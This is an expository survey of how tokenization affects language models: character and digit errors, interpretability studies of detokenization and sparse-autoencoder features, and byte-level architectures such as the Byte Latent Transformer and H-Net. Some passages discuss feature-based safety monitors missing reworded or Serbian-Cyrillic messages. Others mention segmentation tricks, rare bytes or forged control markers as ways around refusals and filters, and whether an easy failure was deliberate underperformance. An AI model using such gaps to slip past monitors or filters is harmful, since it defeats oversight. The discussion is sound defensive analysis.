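Many of these failures have faded, and the rest are arguably minor problems that larger models, reasoning and code will remove. The "strawberry" question is now a poor test. Rabe and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that many models had improved on it, although some recent ones still failed on small variants. In Larni and colleagues' tests, models with at least 27 billion parameters usually scored above 90 percent on four of the six tasks: counting characters, finding a letter, recognising palindromes and picking the longest string.

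Reasoning produces uneven gains, although it should help because a model can write a word out letter by letter or put commas into a number, then work on those new tokens. Gemma4-31B scored about the same on the four easier tasks with and without reasoning. On palindromes, reasoning raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 91.9 to 95.5 percent when the prompt had no worked examples, but lowered it from 95.2 to 88.6 percent when the prompt had four.

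Two of the tasks remained hard. One was to find the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one string into another. GPT-OSS-20B scored 89 percent, and the other models scored between 0 and 43 percent. The other was to return the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. The best score was 6.75 percent, and most models scored below 1 percent. Models larger than these eight may do better.

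A program can do both tasks exactly, and Larni and colleagues recommend using one. But the model still has to write the right program and copy the string into it correctly. In *StringLLM* (2024), three small models solved 14 to 22 percent of tasks on random strings by writing programs. Fine-tuning raised this to between 67 and 74 percent, so the low scores were largely due to a lack of training.

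Dates and code raise similar problems. Grouping from the left cuts the date 20240315 into 202|403|15, so the middle token contains the last digit of the year and the whole month. Baeumel and colleagues cite Bhatia and colleagues (2025), who identify the splitting of dates as a bottleneck in reasoning about time, and Mostafa and colleagues (2025), who find that tokenization affects code analysis. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the same as in addition, but have not tested this.

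### When a wrong digit matters

For safety, these errors matter most when a model copies or computes a figure and nobody checks it. GPT-3.5's typical mistake would have turned 11,831,536 into something like 11,851,536, which has the right length and first three digits. A reader could easily miss that in a budget, and a wrong digit in a dose or an account number could do serious harm. But such errors are easy to catch with software, which can redo the sum and compare a copied identifier with the original, whatever tokenizer the model uses.

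The errors are not evidence about a model's aims. Datta and colleagues found that late layers suppress the right count even in pretrained models without instruction tuning, which suggests that the suppression is not concealment. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1", whatever the word. If a capable model fails an easy sum, an evaluator should repeat the sum with commas or with spaces between the digits before suspecting that it failed on purpose.

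## How tokenization shapes what interpretability tools find

Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal activity to try to work out what it computes. They record this activity token by token, so the tokenizer determines how many vectors a word has at each layer. Some tools, such as Wolf and colleagues' refusal probes, read only one token position.

Researchers also use tokens to label features, the recurring components that a tool separates out of a model's activity. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes two features. One responds most strongly to tokens such as "matrix", "rows", "theta" and "digits", and the paper interprets it as a feature for structured mathematics. The other responds to "think", "formula", "remember" and "must", which suggests procedural language, but it also responds to common function words, so that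 label is less certain.

### Experiments on single-token words

To find out how a model represents "table", a researcher has to decide which vector to examine. If "table" is one token, there is only one candidate at each layer. If it is split into ta|ble, the researcher could use the first piece, the last piece or an average, and might get different answers. Many experiments also copy activations from one prompt into another, which is simplest when both prompts have the same number of tokens. Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing single-token words.

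Testing only single-token words also limits the experiments mostly to common words. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) started with 338,850 English words and kept those that a model's tokenizer encodes as one token. This left 7,521 words with GPT-2's tokenizer, 8,933 with Llama 2's and 28,006 with Gemma 2's. It excludes most names, technical terms and rare words. Even fewer words would remain in a language with a high token premium, so findings about single-token words are hardest to extend to the languages whose words the tokenizer splits most.

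### How early layers reassemble a word

Busigin and Pinter summarise two earlier studies of detokenization, the process that combines a word's pieces in the early layers. Feucht and colleagues (2024) found that in early layers, the vector at a word's last piece loses information about the tokens before it. Kaplan and colleagues (2025) found that a representation of the whole word becomes readable at that position in the early to middle layers. They proposed two stages, in which attention gathers the pieces and a feed-forward network then retrieves the word. (Attention is the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward network after it processes each token's vector separately.)

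Busigin and Pinter tested what each part contributes in Llama-2-7B. They took words that are single tokens and gave them to the model in two pieces. The vector for the intact word then served as the target:

$$\text{canonicity}=\cos(h_{\text{last piece}},\,h_{\text{whole word}}).$$

Both vectors come from the second-to-last layer, and a score of 1 means they point in the same direction. In the highest-scoring fifth of splits, the model's most likely next token matched the one for the intact word 78 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent in the lowest-scoring fifth. The model represents ad|vanced almost exactly like "advanced" and continues with words such as "technology". After advance|d, it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the d as the start of "draft" or "diet".

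The main experiment compares pairs of splits that share one piece. Llama 2 reassembles po|or well (0.91) and err|or badly (0.48). Both end in "or", so the difference must come from the earlier piece, and only attention can carry information from that piece to the last position. Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output of the second layer (Layer 1 in their numbering, which starts at zero) from po|or into err|or and let the model continue. On average over such pairs, this closed 53 percent of the gap, moving the vector for a split like err|or about halfway to the one for a word like "poor".

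In the second set of pairs, the two words share their first piece, as in fo|lder (0.94) and fo|od (0.51). Copying the attention output closed only 1 percent of the gap, because attention sends nearly the same signal in both cases. Copying the feed-forward output in the same layer closed 53 percent. Detokenization therefore starts with attention, which adds a weak signal from the earlier piece to the last piece's vector. The feed-forward network then combines this signal with the last piece. When Busigin and Pinter copied attention outputs between ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", the effect was about an eighth as large, so the signal is mostly specific to split words.

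They disagree with Kaplan and colleagues about the second stage, concluding that the network doesn't look up a stored word. Their evidence is that canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 when they gradually increased the feed-forward output from zero to its normal strength. This is weak evidence, since gradually turning up the result of a lookup could also produce a smooth rise.

Words split into more pieces take more layers to approach the target. Two-piece words were 80 percent of the way there by Layer 2 and six-piece words by Layer 6, with the middle pieces passing the signal along. Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested, from eight model families, but at different depths. The table shows six of the models.

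| Model | Tokenizer | Position encoding | Layer where 80% of the gap is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | GPT-2 | Rotary | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B | Llama 2 | Rotary | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | GPT-NeoX | Rotary | 3 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | GPT-2 | Learned | 5 |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | Learned | 7 |
| OPT-6.7B | GPT-2 | Learned | 10 |

The depth varies with the position encoding, the method a model uses to track token order. The tokenizer doesn't determine the depth, since GPT-2's tokenizer appears at both ends of the table. Rotary encoding gives attention the distance between two tokens directly, which may make it easier to find the preceding piece. Models with learned encoding have to compute this distance from absolute positions. Busigin and Pinter haven't tested this explanation.

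This method works only for English words that also exist as a single token, because other words have no intact version to compare with. In normal use, the model would never receive "poor" split as po|or, because its tokenizer always keeps the word whole. The experiments therefore show how a model repairs an unusual segmentation, which helps explain why models can read such text. It is still unknown whether the same mechanism handles a surname or a drug name that the tokenizer always splits.

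### Features that respond to a few tokens

A sparse autoencoder describes each vector as a combination of a few features. For a vector *h*, a common version computes

$$z=\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}})\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each number in *z* is the strength of one feature. ReLU sets negative values to zero and TopK keeps only the *K* largest. Training adjusts the weights so that $\hat h$ comes close to *h*. In one recent setup, the vectors have 4,096 numbers and the autoencoder has 65,536 features, of which about 128 are active at a time. Because the autoencoder has to rebuild the vector of every token, training can favor features that represent individual tokens.

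Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for features that respond to a single vocabulary entry and its variants. Their definition counts only tokens that begin a word. In GPT-2 Small, only 364 of 294,912 features met it, and 91 percent of those were in the first layer. Without the word-start requirement, 4,227 features met the same thresholds, so most features tied to one token respond to word fragments and other entries that the main analysis leaves out.

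Deleting a single-token feature usually made the model less likely to produce that token. Cho and colleagues report that, on the same base model, the damage can last with one family of autoencoders, while the model recovers almost immediately with another. The model and its tokenizer are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the autoencoders. The study's comparisons between models can't isolate the tokenizer's effect, because the models also differ in training data and design.

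The tokens that activate a feature can also mislead researchers about what it represents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined a common way of finding features for reasoning. Researchers run a model on worked solutions and on ordinary web text, then pick the features whose activity differs most. But worked solutions contain many more phrases like "let's" and "wait" than web text does, so a feature could be picked just because it responds to those phrases.

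To test this, they took the 100 best candidate features in each setup and inserted a few of each one's strongest tokens into ordinary text. The table shows how much this raised the features' activity in three models, with mathematics problems as the reasoning text.

| Model | Large rise | Medium | Small | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 18% | 28% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8% | 9% | 29% | 54% |
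| Gemma-2-2B | 2% | 18% | 36% | 44% |

In the main experiments, which used other models, the share of candidate features that responded at least slightly to inserted tokens was 59 to 94 percent in an early version of the paper and 45 to 90 percent in the conference version. On a separate measure, 30 to 78 percent of the candidates had more than half of their activity on only 30 tokens. The second measure shows heavy dependence on a few tokens, whereas many of the features that responded to inserted tokens did so only weakly.

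Ma and colleagues then asked a language model to write counterexamples for each feature that the inserted tokens had not triggered. These were passages that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and passages that contained reasoning but should not. None of the 196 features in the main experiments passed. The standard was strict, because a feature had to respond to reasoning in any domain and any wording. The researchers acknowledge that a model might spread reasoning over many features, none of which would pass alone.

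The conference version also gives a mathematical reason why sparse autoencoders favour simple cues. Suppose a vector contains a steady cue of size *a* in one direction and varied content of total size *b* spread evenly over *k* − 1 other directions. An autoencoder that keeps the *K* largest components keeps the cue whenever it is large enough. On average, the share of the varied content's energy (its squared size) that it keeps is at most

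$$\frac{K}{k-1}\big(2\log(2(k-1))+2\big).$$

With *K* = 10 and 10,000 directions, this is about 2 percent. The result assumes that the content has no structure of its own, which is probably too pessimistic for real reasoning.

Tokens don't appear in the proof, and "wait" would be common in worked solutions whichever tokenizer the model used. The reliance on a few tokens therefore probably comes mostly from how people and models write out their reasoning, the method of choosing features, and the pressure to use few features. A different vocabulary might change which tokens rank highest, but it would be unlikely to turn these features into reasoning features.

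### The same sentence in another script

Models have too many features for people to label by hand, so another language model usually reads the passages that activate a feature most and writes a short label. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether features labeled this way respond to the same content in other languages and scripts. Serbian is useful for this test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert text from one script to the other without changing the words.

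The study used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and recorded which features of Gemma-3-27B were active at each sentence's last token. The overlap between two versions of a sentence is the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in either. If two versions activate 20 features each and share 16, the overlap is 16/24, or 0.67.

When only the script changed, feature overlap averaged 0.73, compared with 0.66 when only the English wording changed and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian. An English sentence and a reworded Russian translation share no script, language or wording, but their overlap reached 0.57 in the layer where it was highest. The overlap between unrelated sentences in the two languages averaged 0.13. Many features therefore respond to meaning, and changing only the script affects them fairly little.

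The labels were less dependable. Karne selected features whose labels described content and which responded to a sentence both in English and in a reworded Russian translation. The table shows how often these features failed to respond to another version of the same sentence.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
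| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" did not respond to the Cyrillic version of a sentence about a Polish skier, but it responded to the other three versions. At layer 53, the failure rate averaged over both Serbian scripts was about four times the rate for reworded English. Part of that gap probably comes from how the features were selected, since each had to respond to English and Russian but not to Serbian. This selection does not bias the comparison between the two Serbian scripts.

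The tokenizer could explain some of that difference. Gemma's tokenizer uses 1.98 tokens per word for the Latin versions and 2.26 for the Cyrillic ones. Karne checked whether sentences with a larger difference in token count had less feature overlap, and found that token counts accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in overlap. This makes a simple effect of length unlikely. But the two scripts use different tokens in every sentence, and a harm that affected all sentences equally wouldn't show up in this comparison. The check also measured feature overlap, not the failure rates in the table.

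Karne attributes this to the amount of training text. Russian accounts for 6 to 7 percent of the pages in recent versions of Common Crawl and Serbian for less than 0.3 percent, probably with less of it in Cyrillic than in Latin script. As with answer quality in African languages, it is hard to separate the effect of scarce training text from that of the tokenizer.

A safety monitor could work in English and fail in other languages. Suppose a company watches for fraud with a single feature that behaves like the average one at layer 53. Of 1,000 English messages that trigger the feature, it would miss about 73 after rewording and about 346 after translation into Serbian Cyrillic, even if users weren't trying to evade the monitor. This is only an illustration, because Karne's sentences came from news, textbooks and travel guides, and the study didn't test a working monitor. A monitor that combines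 many features could miss fewer messages, since a more general feature might respond when the specific one doesn't.

Karne suggests writing labels from examples in several languages, or flagging features that respond inconsistently to translations. Either would warn people who rely on the label, but the feature would still miss the same messages. To make the monitor work in Serbian, a developer has to test it on Serbian text in both scripts and choose features or thresholds that work for both.

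### Autoencoders for longer passages

One response to token-dependent features is to stop describing tokens one by one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained autoencoders on chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. For a chunk *A* of $L_A$ tokens, the input is the average vector

$$\mu_A=\frac{1}{L_A}\sum_{t=1}^{L_A}h_t.$$

One version, Mean-Chunk, learns to rebuild this average. Another, Cross-Chunk, learns to predict the average of a neighbouring chunk, which the model processed separately. Neighbouring passages usually share a subject but few exact phrases, so features for the subject should help more with this task than features for particular words. A third version combines both tasks.

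Wang and colleagues compared these with two token-level autoencoders on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B, using the same billion tokens of training text and the same number of features.

- In a random sample of 1,000 features, 34.8 percent of Mean-Chunk's stood for a general concept, compared with 17.2 percent for the standard token-level autoencoder.
- Given one passage, Cross-Chunk ranked the matching passage from the same document among the top five candidates 77.0 percent of the time, although the two shared few words. The better token-level autoencoder managed 64.1 percent.
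- When passages about a change of plan no longer contained cue words such as "wait", Mean-Chunk's chosen feature still detected 66 percent of them. The token-level features detected under 5 percent.

The last result is the most relevant to Ma and colleagues' criticism, because it comes from passages that keep the reasoning but not the cue. But it covers only one of the five kinds of reasoning in the test, and on the original passages one of the token-level autoencoders detected more than Mean-Chunk did. The retrieval test suits the new method because it requires one description of a whole passage, which chunk-level autoencoders learn to produce. Token-level autoencoders describe each token, and the researchers average the results. All the results come from one layer of one model, and about two thirds of Mean-Chunk's features still didn't stand for a general concept.

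Averaging also discards the position of a word within the chunk. Studying how a model handles one name, or building a monitor that reacts to a single sentence, would still require a finer-grained method. Because Wang and colleagues measure chunks in tokens, the tokenizer still affects how much text a feature describes. At the rates Karne measured for Gemma's tokenizer, a 128-token chunk holds about 103 English words but only 57 words of Serbian in Cyrillic. Splitting the text by sentence would reduce this difference.

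### Judging a tokenizer by its early layers

Busigin and Pinter found that a simple probe on early-layer activity can predict whether a model will reassemble a split word. In Llama-2-7B, the probe scored 0.94 on isolated words and 0.97 in running text, where 0.5 is guessing. They compared only the best and worst fifths of the splits, which made the task easier. They suggest that early layers could also be used to evaluate tokenizers, which would avoid test scores that mix the quality of the tokenizer with that of the model.

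They haven't tried this, and their results show why it would be difficult. GPT-J and OPT-6.7B both use GPT-2's tokenizer, but GPT-J is 80 percent of the way to the whole word by Layer 1 and OPT-6.7B only by Layer 10. A comparison between two existing models would therefore mostly measure their position encodings. Comparing tokenizers requires models trained identically except for the tokenizer, such as those in TokSuite or those released with TokEval. Training the same kind of autoencoder on each of these models would also show how much the features depend on the vocabulary. Few studies have tested this by changing only the tokenizer.

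Another problem is that the measure covers only words that are single tokens, which a tokenizer never splits in normal use. A larger vocabulary also adds rarer words to the test, so a model with one could score worse just because it has seen those words less often. Testing only words that every vocabulary contains would be fairer, but would leave out even more of the names and technical terms that matter most. We also don't know whether models that reassemble words early give better answers. For spelling, keeping the letters accessible may matter more than early reassembly.

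The measure seems more useful for improving the vocabulary of one existing model. Busigin and Pinter cite Mehta and colleagues (2026), who use detokenization to decide which entries to add for poorly served scripts and how to set the new entries' starting vectors.

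## Models that read bytes instead of tokens

A byte-level model reads and writes the 256 possible byte values directly, so developers don't have to choose a vocabulary. The model can't have an entry for a forum username, and nobody has to decide how many entries go to English and Tamil.

The drawback of reading bytes is that sequences become longer. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, count 1,792 GPT-2 tokens as roughly equal to 8,192 bytes of English web text, a ratio of about 4.6. A model that runs all its layers on every byte therefore takes about 4.6 times as many steps as one that reads tokens. Attention compares each position with all earlier ones, so it makes about 21 times as many comparisons (4.6²). Making attention more efficient doesn't solve the problem because, as Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) point out in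 *Byte Latent Transformer*, most of the computation in a large model takes place in the feed-forward layers, which run once for every position.

Earlier byte models dealt with this in different ways. ByT5 (2022) ran every layer on every byte. It handled noisy text well and was competitive with token models trained on four times as much data, but it needed far more computation. MegaByte (2023) grouped bytes into patches of a fixed length and ran its large network once per patch. It matched token models with a billion parameters, but Pagnoni and colleagues found that it performed worse than token models when both used the same amount of computation. MambaByte (2024) replaced attention with a memory of fixed size, which reduces the computation needed for each byte.

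Fixed patches can split the same word differently each time it occurs, and they waste computation by using as much on a run of spaces as on a formula. Two newer designs set patch boundaries based on the text.

### The Byte Latent Transformer

The Byte Latent Transformer, developed at Meta, starts a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict. It works as follows:

1. A small byte model with 100 million parameters reads the text and gives a probability to every possible next byte.
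2. The program calculates the entropy of these probabilities, which is high when many bytes are plausible.
3. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the next byte starts a new patch.
4. A small encoder combines the bytes of each patch into one vector.
5. A large transformer, which has most of the parameters, runs once per patch.
6. A small decoder turns the result into bytes, one at a time.

For the byte at position *i*, the entropy is

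$$H_i=-\sum_{v} p(v\mid x_{<i})\,\log_2 p(v\mid x_{<i}).$$

If eight bytes are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If one byte has a probability of 0.99 and another has 0.01, the entropy is about 0.08 bits.

Pagnoni and colleagues show the patches for a sentence that describes *Game of Thrones* as a fantasy epic by George R.R. Martin. The small model's entropy is above the threshold for the G and for the e that follows, so each starts a patch. The rest of the name is easy to predict after "Ge", and the entropy stays below the threshold until the name ends. The large transformer therefore runs twice for the 18 bytes of the name (G|eorge R.R. Martin), while four-byte patches (Geor|ge R|.R. |Mart|in) would take five runs. In a text about some other George, the surname would probably start a new patch, so the same string can be split differently in different places.

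Later text never changes a patch, because each boundary depends only on earlier bytes. BPE lacks this property. The toy tokenizer from the first section encodes "hu" as h|u, but adding a g turns all three letters into the single token hug.

The developer can also set the average patch length freely. Making tokens longer requires a much larger vocabulary. Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large as Llama 2's, but its average token grew only from 3.7 to 4.4 bytes. Patches of eight bytes would cut the computation needed to run the model by nearly half. Small models with patches this long performed poorly, but at about seven billion parameters they made better predictions than models using Llama 2's tokenizer.

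In the main comparison, Pagnoni and colleagues trained two models of eight billion parameters each, using the same amount of computation. The byte model, with patches of about 4.5 bytes, averaged 61.1 percent on seven benchmarks, and the model with Llama 3's tokenizer averaged 60.0 percent. The researchers lowered the byte model's entropy threshold after training, which improved its scores but created more patches and therefore required more computation per answer.

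### H-Net

The Byte Latent Transformer relies on a separate model to place its boundaries. H-Net, the design that Hwang and colleagues introduced, learns them together with everything else:

1. A small encoder reads every byte and produces a vector for each.
2. A routing module compares each vector with the one before it and calculates a boundary score.
3. Where the score is at least 0.5, the model keeps the vector. It drops the others.
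4. The main network processes only the vectors that remain.
5. The model copies each result to all the bytes up to the next boundary, and a small decoder combines it with the encoder's vectors to predict the next byte.

The boundary score for byte *t* is

$$p_t=\tfrac12\big(1-\cos(q_t,k_{t-1})\big),$$

where *q* and *k* are learned transformations of the two neighbouring vectors. If the vectors are similar, with a cosine of 0.8, the score is 0.1 and the chunk continues. If the cosine is −0.4, the score is 0.7 and a new chunk begins.

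Training such a system is difficult because a boundary is either there or not. A slight change in the weights usually leaves every boundary in place, so training can't tell whether the change would help. H-Net therefore blends each chunk's result $\hat z$ with the blended result for the previous chunk:

$$\bar z_j=P_j\,\hat z_j+(1-P_j)\,\bar z_{j-1}.$$

With a boundary score *P* of 0.7, the decoder receives 70 percent of the new result and 30 percent of the old one. A slightly higher score changes the prediction slightly, so training can adjust the score to improve predictions. When Hwang and colleagues removed this blending, chunk lengths fluctuated severely and predictions became much worse.

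The model could still cheat by making every byte its own chunk. An extra penalty discourages this:

$$L_{\text{ratio}}=\frac{N}{N-1}\big((N-1)FG+(1-F)(1-G)\big).$$

*F* is the share of bytes that start a chunk, *G* is the average boundary score, and *N* is the target chunk length in bytes. With *N* = 6, the penalty is 6 if every byte starts a chunk, 1.2 if none does, and 1 if one in six does. The trained model's chunks averaged about 4.7 bytes, close to the average length of GPT-2's tokens.

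The main network can itself be an H-Net, which gives two levels of chunks. The table shows average accuracy on seven English benchmarks for models that used about the same computation per byte.

| Model | How it groups bytes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | GPT-2's tokenizer | 53.3% |
| MambaByte | No grouping | 44.3% |
| H-Net variant | Every six bytes | 51.6% |
| H-Net variant | At spaces and similar characters | 53.4% |
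| H-Net, one level | Learned | 53.6% |
| H-Net, two levels | Learned | 55.5% |

In English, learning the boundaries barely improved on cutting at spaces, and in larger models the variant that cut at spaces scored higher than the one-level H-Net. The one-level model had learned to put most of its boundaries at spaces. The gain came from the second level, which joined words into units like "the backbone" and "such as". The ordinary transformer used a tokenizer from 2019 and might have done better with a newer one.

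### Equal size or equal computation

Both designs add parts that shorten the sequence. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) left these parts out and trained plain models on every byte. But for the first 30 percent of training, the model read averages of four neighbouring bytes and predicted the next four as a group. Each byte's embedding also included information about the short strings around it.

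At every size, the byte models predicted text better than subword models with the same number of parameters, but they were always worse than subword models trained with the same amount of computation. A byte model runs its layers about four times as often on the same text, so it uses much more computation than a subword model of the same size.

Wang and colleagues tested how much this extra computation matters by having subword models run through their layers four times for each token. This closed most of the gap in prediction, and these models answered questions better than the ordinary byte models. Most of the byte models' advantage at equal size therefore seems to come from the extra computation, which a token model can get in other ways.

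They measured prediction in bits per byte. Token models score better on this measure even before training, so a byte model that beats one has had to overcome that advantage. But better prediction doesn't guarantee better answers, and Schaeffer and Koyejo cite a comparison of byte and token models in which bits per byte and test scores gave conflicting results.

### Speed, conversion and adoption

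Patches reduce computation, but the decoder still generates one byte at a time. For each byte, the computer must reload the decoder's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. In *Fast Byte Latent Transformer*, Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) tried three ways to reduce this loading.

The fastest model works on a block of 4, 8 or 16 blank bytes at once, filling in its most confident predictions first. With blocks of 16, this reduced estimated memory traffic by 87 to 92 percent, but the model wrote worse code. Training it to fill in blocks also weakened it on other tasks. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 74.3 to 66.9 percent.

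A second method lets the small decoder write past the end of a patch. The full model checks the draft and keeps everything up to the first mistake. This saved up to 77 percent without lowering the scores, because the output is what the full model would have written. The third method checks the filled-in blocks in the same way and saved up to 81 percent.

All these savings are estimates. Kallini and colleagues multiplied the number of passes through each part of the model by the size of that part's weights, assuming that the model serves few requests at once. They didn't report how long the answers took to generate.

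Drafting works well for bytes because most are easy to predict. When Wang and colleagues paired a draft model of 200 million parameters with a model of one billion, the large model accepted 9.5 drafted bytes per pass. The equivalent pair of subword models also covered 9.5 bytes per pass, in 2.8 tokens. The byte draft model still has to run more often.

Developers can also convert an existing token model into one that reads bytes. Pagnoni and colleagues copied Llama 3.1's inner layers into a Byte Latent Transformer and trained it on 220 billion tokens' worth of text. The converted model scored 63.7 percent on the exam-style test MMLU, close to the original's 66.3 percent and far above the 25.2 percent of a byte model trained from scratch on the same text. On ARC-Easy, however, it scored 66.6 percent, well below the original's 83.4 percent.

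Newer methods train a byte model to imitate a token model's predictions. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) uses the H-Net design for the byte model. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) reports that a byte model with a billion parameters eventually overtakes a distilled token model, but uses about 31 percent more computation on the same text. A byte model that learns from a token model's predictions might also copy its mistakes on glitch tokens.

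No widely used chat model is known to read raw bytes. Kallini and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that byte-level models had seen "limited adoption", which they attributed to cost. The GPT, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in earlier sections all use tokenizers. In biology, however, Hwang and colleagues note that leading DNA models read single base pairs.

### Glitch tokens and unusual segmentations

A byte model can't have a glitch token like " SolidGoldMagikarp", because it reads that string as 18 common bytes. It may have learned nothing about the name, but it can still copy and spell it. Thirteen of the 256 byte values do remain untrained, because they never occur in valid UTF-8 text.

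The Byte Latent Transformer brings back something like a vocabulary. For each byte, it looks up extra vectors for the strings of three to eight bytes that end there, in tables with 500,000 rows. There are far more possible strings than rows, so unrelated strings share a vector, and a rare string could get a misleading one. The model adds these vectors to the byte's own embedding, so the spelling should remain readable.

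Plain byte models have no alternative segmentations, since each Unicode string has exactly one byte sequence. An attacker therefore can't weaken a refusal by splitting "Tokens" in one of 52 ways. Misspellings and look-alike characters still change the bytes, though. Even "é" has two Unicode encodings that look the same on screen, one with two bytes and one with three.

Someone who runs a patch-based model with open weights can also move the patch boundaries. After training, Pagnoni and colleagues lowered the threshold that determines these boundaries, and the model's scores improved. But they tested a pretrained model, so it is unknown whether a safety-trained one would still refuse harmful requests if its patches were unusual.

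Byte models need control markers too. ByT5's vocabulary has 259 entries, one for each of the 256 byte values and three reserved ones. A program that converts a message only into its bytes can't produce a reserved entry, so nobody can forge a control token by typing it. This protection fails if the program converts typed markers into real ones, and text that looks like a turn boundary can still mislead the model.

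### Invalid output

A token model usually writes whole characters, while a byte model has to write them one byte at a time. In UTF-8, the first byte of a character determines how many bytes follow. The Hindi letter न is encoded as the bytes 224, 164 and 168. After 224, the next two bytes must lie between 128 and 191. If the model writes 224, 164 and then 65, the code for "A", the result is not valid UTF-8 and cannot be decoded correctly.

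Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, studied how a model learns these rules. They trained a model with 355 million parameters on English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The model was only partly byte-level, because it had a vocabulary of 8,000 entries and used bytes only for characters outside it. Its general prediction error levelled off after 2.1 billion tokens of training, but the validity of its bytes levelled off only after 4.2 billion, so a developer who watches only the prediction error could stop training too early.

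A character's length in bytes was a greater problem for the model than its rarity. Among three-byte characters, the model's output was about as valid for those missing from its training data as for common ones. Four-byte characters were much harder. The training data contained only one, a heart emoji, and the model wrote that emoji in all 43 cases when the researchers gave it only the first byte of a different four-byte character.

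Software can prevent invalid output by blocking every byte that would break the rules, but it can't make the model choose the right character. Given a sentence and the first bytes of the missing character, the model completed the character correctly only 60.3 percent of the time. Moon and colleagues found 51 failures in which the model had given the right bytes a higher probability than the ones it wrote. The wrong byte was permitted in all 51, so blocking would not have changed the output.

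Models that more often write in bytes seem to be better at completing characters. Llama 2, which has a small vocabulary, completed 33.1 percent of the characters, while a Qwen3.5 model with a much larger vocabulary completed 0.5 percent. A full byte-level model works with bytes even more often, but Moon and colleagues didn't test one. They also hypothesize that an attacker could use rare bytes to make a model produce garbage or to get past a safety filter.

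### Spelling, numbers and typing errors

Bytes help most with spelling. Wang and colleagues tested their models on CUTE, the test of spelling and editing described earlier. At one billion parameters, the byte model scored 99.6 percent and the subword model scored 76.4 percent. At three billion parameters, the subword model reached 80.8 percent, still below the 99.2 percent scored by a byte model with 200 million. Byte models also did better at reading text in images.

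The Byte Latent Transformer scored 54.1 percent on CUTE, compared with 27.5 percent for a token model trained on the same data. The gains were uneven:

| Task | Llama 3's tokenizer | Byte Latent Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Spell a word | 1.1% | 99.9% |
| Replace a letter | 0.4% | 48.7% |
| Swap two letters | 2.6% | 11.5% |
| Insert a letter | 7.5% | 7.6% |
| Delete a word | 75.5% | 56.1% |

The 1.1 percent figure for spelling is suspiciously low, since Edman and colleagues, who designed the test, found that token models spell common words very well. Pagnoni and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts might have helped the token models. Oddly, a byte model with 200 million parameters scores 99 percent in one study, while one with eight billion scores 54 percent in another. The two teams probably ran the test differently, so only the gaps within each study are informative.

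For arithmetic, a plain byte model receives each digit separately, like a token model that gives each digit its own token. A model that groups bytes into patches might instead receive numbers in groups of varying length. Most digits of an unfamiliar number should start their own patch because they are hard to predict, but a well-known year might fit into a single patch.

Whether byte models handle noisy text better than token models depends on the type of noise. Hwang and colleagues altered the questions of a multiple-choice test called HellaSwag, on which guessing gives 25 percent. When all letters were capitalized, the two-level H-Net scored 61.7 percent and the token model 43.0 percent. When a space was also added after every letter, both scored about 31 percent. A token model can also match a byte model if it is trained on more data. On similar noise, the Byte Latent Transformer averaged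 64.3 percent and a token model trained on the same data averaged 56.9 percent, but Llama 3.1, a token model trained on 16 times as much data, also reached 64.3 percent.

TokSuite found only a small benefit from reading bytes. On altered text, the model with ByT5's byte tokenizer lost 22 percent of its accuracy on average, the same as three token models and slightly less than the overall average of 24 percent. It did well on misspelled English but lost 53 percent on styled letters. A circled "a" is three bytes unrelated to the byte for "a", so reading bytes doesn't help there. Altıntaş and colleagues did not test models that group bytes into patches, and they trained their byte model on less text than the others.

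### Languages with long encodings

In a plain byte model, a language's premium is its byte premium, which is 3.51 for Burmese and 3.94 for Shan. Text in these languages would still cost more, fill the context window sooner and take longer to generate, but the gap is far smaller than with a tokenizer that has no merges for their scripts.

Patches could reduce the difference, because the large network runs once per patch. The formula for the token premium then applies to patches instead of tokens. If English patches average 4.5 bytes, Burmese patches would need to average 15.8 bytes, or about five characters, for equal treatment. The first two bytes of each Burmese character should be easy to predict, because the first is always 225 and the second has only three possible values, so a good model rarely needs to start a new patch inside a character. But a patcher trained on little Burmese will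 predict the text poorly and cut it into more patches. A language with little training text could then require more computation, just as it does with BPE. The small encoder and decoder also run on every byte, however long the patches are.

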